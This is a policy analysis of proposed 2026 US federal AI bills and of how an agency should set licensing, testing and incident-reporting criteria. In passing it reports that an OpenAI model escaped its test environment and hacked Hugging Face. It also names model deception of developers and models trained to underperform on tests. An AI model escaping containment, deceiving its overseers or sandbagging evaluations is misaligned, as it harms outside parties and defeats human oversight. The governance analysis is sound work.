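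Incident reporting depends least on the state of the science. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that an earlier draft allowed 15 days. It also notes that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

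The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so guidance would help. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Before penalizing any developer, the agency should explain whether a breakout counts if the model harms nobody outside the company, and it could use this incident as an example.

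### Principles first, rules first or wide discretion

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a different approach, starting with high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be "safe and secure". Under this proposal, regulators and outside parties would closely oversee how developers comply, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. Requirements would become more specific as safety practices matured, though some could be specific from the start, because the right level of detail varies by requirement.

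Their proposal addresses how precise the criteria should be, not which procedure the agency should use to set them. The agency could adopt their principles by notice and comment and then apply them through orders. It would still face the problem of deference if it later tried to give a vague rule a precise meaning.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind the proposal and concede that a regime with more rules may be better if these are wrong. They assume that:

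- the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly;
- many safety practices are still new;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
- developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

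The sixth is the most open to doubt. Developers have a reason to design easy tests, and an agency that knows too little to design a good test may also fail to notice an easy one. Schuett and colleagues try to address this with close oversight and more expertise, so their approach depends heavily on whether Congress funds enough staff. If it doesn't, a crude rule may be safer than a principle the agency can't enforce.

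The last assumption holds for only some criteria. A large developer can probably live with not knowing exactly how much uplift is material, because it can add safeguards after the agency decides. It would find it harder to deal with learning after a training run that it should have kept early copies of the model. So the case for principles is strongest for the acceptable test result, and weak for record-keeping and incident reports.

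Advocates of setting specific standards first are worried about what happens before those standards exist. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a common scale of AI hazards, modeled on the U.S. government's categories for nuclear facilities and biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal science, security and health agencies would publish the scale within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The framework mainly argues that independent examiners can't enforce standards that don't exist, and that companies currently write their own.

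Published thresholds also make favoritism harder to hide. The government published no criteria when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. If the agency had published the 20-point threshold, officials who licensed a favored developer's model with a 25-point gap would have to justify the exception.

Even with a fixed number, officials could still favor a company when they grant waivers, choose testers or decide which software the comparison teams may use. And if the number is wrong, the agency will apply a bad standard to everyone. The agency can start publishing reasons for its decisions before it knows the right number, and those reasons offer some protection against favoritism because a rejected developer can compare its case with earlier ones. But a developer may hesitate to sue the agency that will judge its next model. Rules-first advocates therefore have the better argument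 for anything the agency can measure well, such as security controls and reporting deadlines.

Advocates of wide discretion fear that any fixed test will soon be outdated or gamed. Smith writes that speed may be a regulator's most important attribute, and that a regulator must be free to respond to breakthroughs "in a bold and flexible manner". An agency with wide discretion could change the test whenever it suspected that a developer had trained a model to do badly on it.

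The agency can prevent much of this gaming without hiding the standard. It could vary the simulated network but publish what it measures and how large an effect it will accept, much as a driving examiner can change the route even though every learner knows what counts as failing. The risk that tests will become outdated is a good reason to keep some numbers out of rules, but it hardly applies to a duty to keep records. How well discretion works also depends on who holds it, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can replace the leaders of a licensing commission at will. Smith warns that vague requirements could leave critical gaps, and doesn't ask for unlimited discretion.

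### Statutory tools that change the tradeoff

Much of this disagreement depends on the assumption that rules are slow, orders are unpredictable and guidance gives no legal protection. Congress can change all three in the licensing statute.

A deadline for the first rule keeps the agency from deciding case by case indefinitely, but it has to be realistic. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for each of three rulemakings, covering developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. Two full White House reviews and a 60-day comment period alone would take 240 days. Even with no White House review, the responsible office would have only 120 days outside the comment period to write three rules and answer the comments. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that the bill creates this office in a single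 line of its definitions.

If the agency misses a deadline, a court can order it to act but can't write the rule, so Congress can provide a fallback. In 1984 Congress told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes, and banned landfilling any waste that still had no standard at the final deadline. A similar fallback that stopped all AI licenses would punish developers for the agency's delay. A simple default in the statute, such as a 72-hour reporting deadline, would be fairer, and the agency could replace it.

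**A duty to publish reasoned decisions.** The APA doesn't require an agency to explain why it granted a license, so Congress would have to add that duty if it wanted orders to guide later applicants. The duty should cover settlements too. The FRONTIER Act has a partial version for emergency orders, which could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary of Commerce would have to publish final orders and explain any redactions. But a provisional order, which can last up to 45 days, would go to Congress and not to the public. The public would see the reasons for lifting it early, but if it expired, the Secretary would not have to publish anything. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, which is shorter than the 45-day limit.

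**Codification after a set number of cases.** Courts are poorly placed to decide when an agency has seen enough cases to write a rule, as Deacon argues in defending *Chenery II*. Congress could decide instead. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision, but a licensing statute might include this one (the wording is invented):

> "Material uplift" has the meaning the agency gives it by rule or in a published order. Two years after the first such order, or after five of them, whichever comes first, the agency shall propose a rule defining the term or publish its reasons for waiting.

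If three of the agency's ten yearly applications concerned material uplift, it would issue five orders on it in about 20 months. Without the time limit, the agency could put off the rule by settling cases. The clause requires only a proposal because the comments might show that the agency isn't ready to set a number.

**Sunsets.** Congress could make numerical criteria expire unless the agency adopts them again. The agency would then have to reconsider old numbers, but a short sunset would leave it little time to learn from experience. If a new rule needs 300 days of formal waiting, an agency with a one-year sunset would have to send the replacement to the White House about 65 days after the first version took effect. A two-year sunset would give it about 14 months. The statute should also specify what happens if the agency is late, so that a backlog doesn't end an important safeguard. The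 FRONTIER Act's framework rules don't expire, but the Act requires yearly reviews of them. Its final emergency orders expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew one only by making a new finding based on current facts.

**Safe harbors for applicants who followed guidance.** A safe harbor would let developers rely on guidance without making it compulsory. Suppose the statute barred the agency from penalizing a developer, or refusing it a license, for lacking records described as unnecessary in the guidance in force when training began. The agency then couldn't refuse Developer D a license solely because of its missing copies, but it still could if it had evidence that D's model was dangerous.

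This protection would further encourage doing exactly what the guidance recommends, which could discourage better tests. It would also bind the agency to promises it made without hearing from people they might harm, such as the water utilities. Congress could reduce both problems by limiting the safe harbor to guidance that the agency had first published for comment, and by requiring the agency to consider other methods fairly. The FRONTIER Act protects auditors in a similar way: an injured person could sue a licensed auditor only for willful misconduct, and an auditor that followed the government's regulations, guidelines and recommendations could not be guilty of it.

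Congress should expressly delegate to the agency the power to define important terms. The invented clause above does this with the words "by rule or in a published order", which let the agency use either procedure.

### The 2026 federal proposals

Four proposals in Congress would divide this work in different ways. Unlike the MONITOR Act, none would clearly require a developer to get a license before releasing a model.

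| Proposal | Who would write the standards | Power to stop a model | License for models? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by notice and comment | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | No, but auditors need one | Introduced July 23; revision announced November 19 |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not stated in the sponsors' announcement | Emergency authority for serious and immediate dangers | None mentioned in the announcement | Outline released November 19; bill text to follow |
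| AI Kill Switch Act | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Department of Homeland Security, in certain emergencies | No | Introduced July 23 |
| Senate draft | Still under negotiation in September | Government could block certain releases | Depends on the final wording | No published text as of September 14 |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, another sponsor, released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow (Targeted News Service).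 The details here come from the July text and may change.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow". The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each large developer would write its own framework and choose its own risk thresholds. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend, since the bill sets a broad standard and outsiders check how developers meet it.

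It also makes the most important individual decisions about auditors rather than models. An organization seeking an auditor's license must submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. A threshold like the 20-point line could therefore first appear in an auditor's plan. Two auditors might get approval for different thresholds, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. The bill provides some protection, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for audits by rule and would have to revoke the license of an auditor whose methods became obsolete.

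A bad audit would not by itself stop a release. The developer would have to explain how it planned to fix the problems and publish a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections mandatory. But the bill expressly allows the government to halt a model only through an emergency order from the Secretary, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to support a final order with written facts and reasons and apply any assessment methods the department had published. If the department had published none, it could skip the technical assessment, so it would have a reason not to publish any. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

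The bill would require large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee before they could develop or release a frontier model. The APA counts a "registration" as a license, so this requirement might technically qualify. But the statement covers information such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the Under Secretary would have no power to reject it because a model is dangerous. The bill contains no license criteria of the kind an agency would need for material uplift.

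The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks, and let states adopt stronger protections. Representative Jacobs says it would adapt as the technology changes. That will depend on who can amend its requirements and by what procedure, which the announcement doesn't specify. Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

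The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Roll Call reports that it would require developers of the most powerful models to have a way to shut them down, with fines of up to $2 million a day for not having one. Ignoring a government shutdown order could cost $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. That decision resembles setting the threshold for needing a license and likewise belongs in a rule, because developers have to know whether they must build the switch.

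The Senate draft could come closest to licensing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that developers would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the three senators leading the talks, wants to require developers to work with government experts on testing.

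The draft would create a veto if developers could release a model unless the government objected, but if they had to submit the model and wait for an answer, the government's permission would be a license under the APA. Either way, officials would need criteria for deciding which models are unsafe. If Congress enacted the blocking power without specifying how to set those criteria, the government would probably develop them in its first few decisions, when it had the least experience and developers had the least warning.
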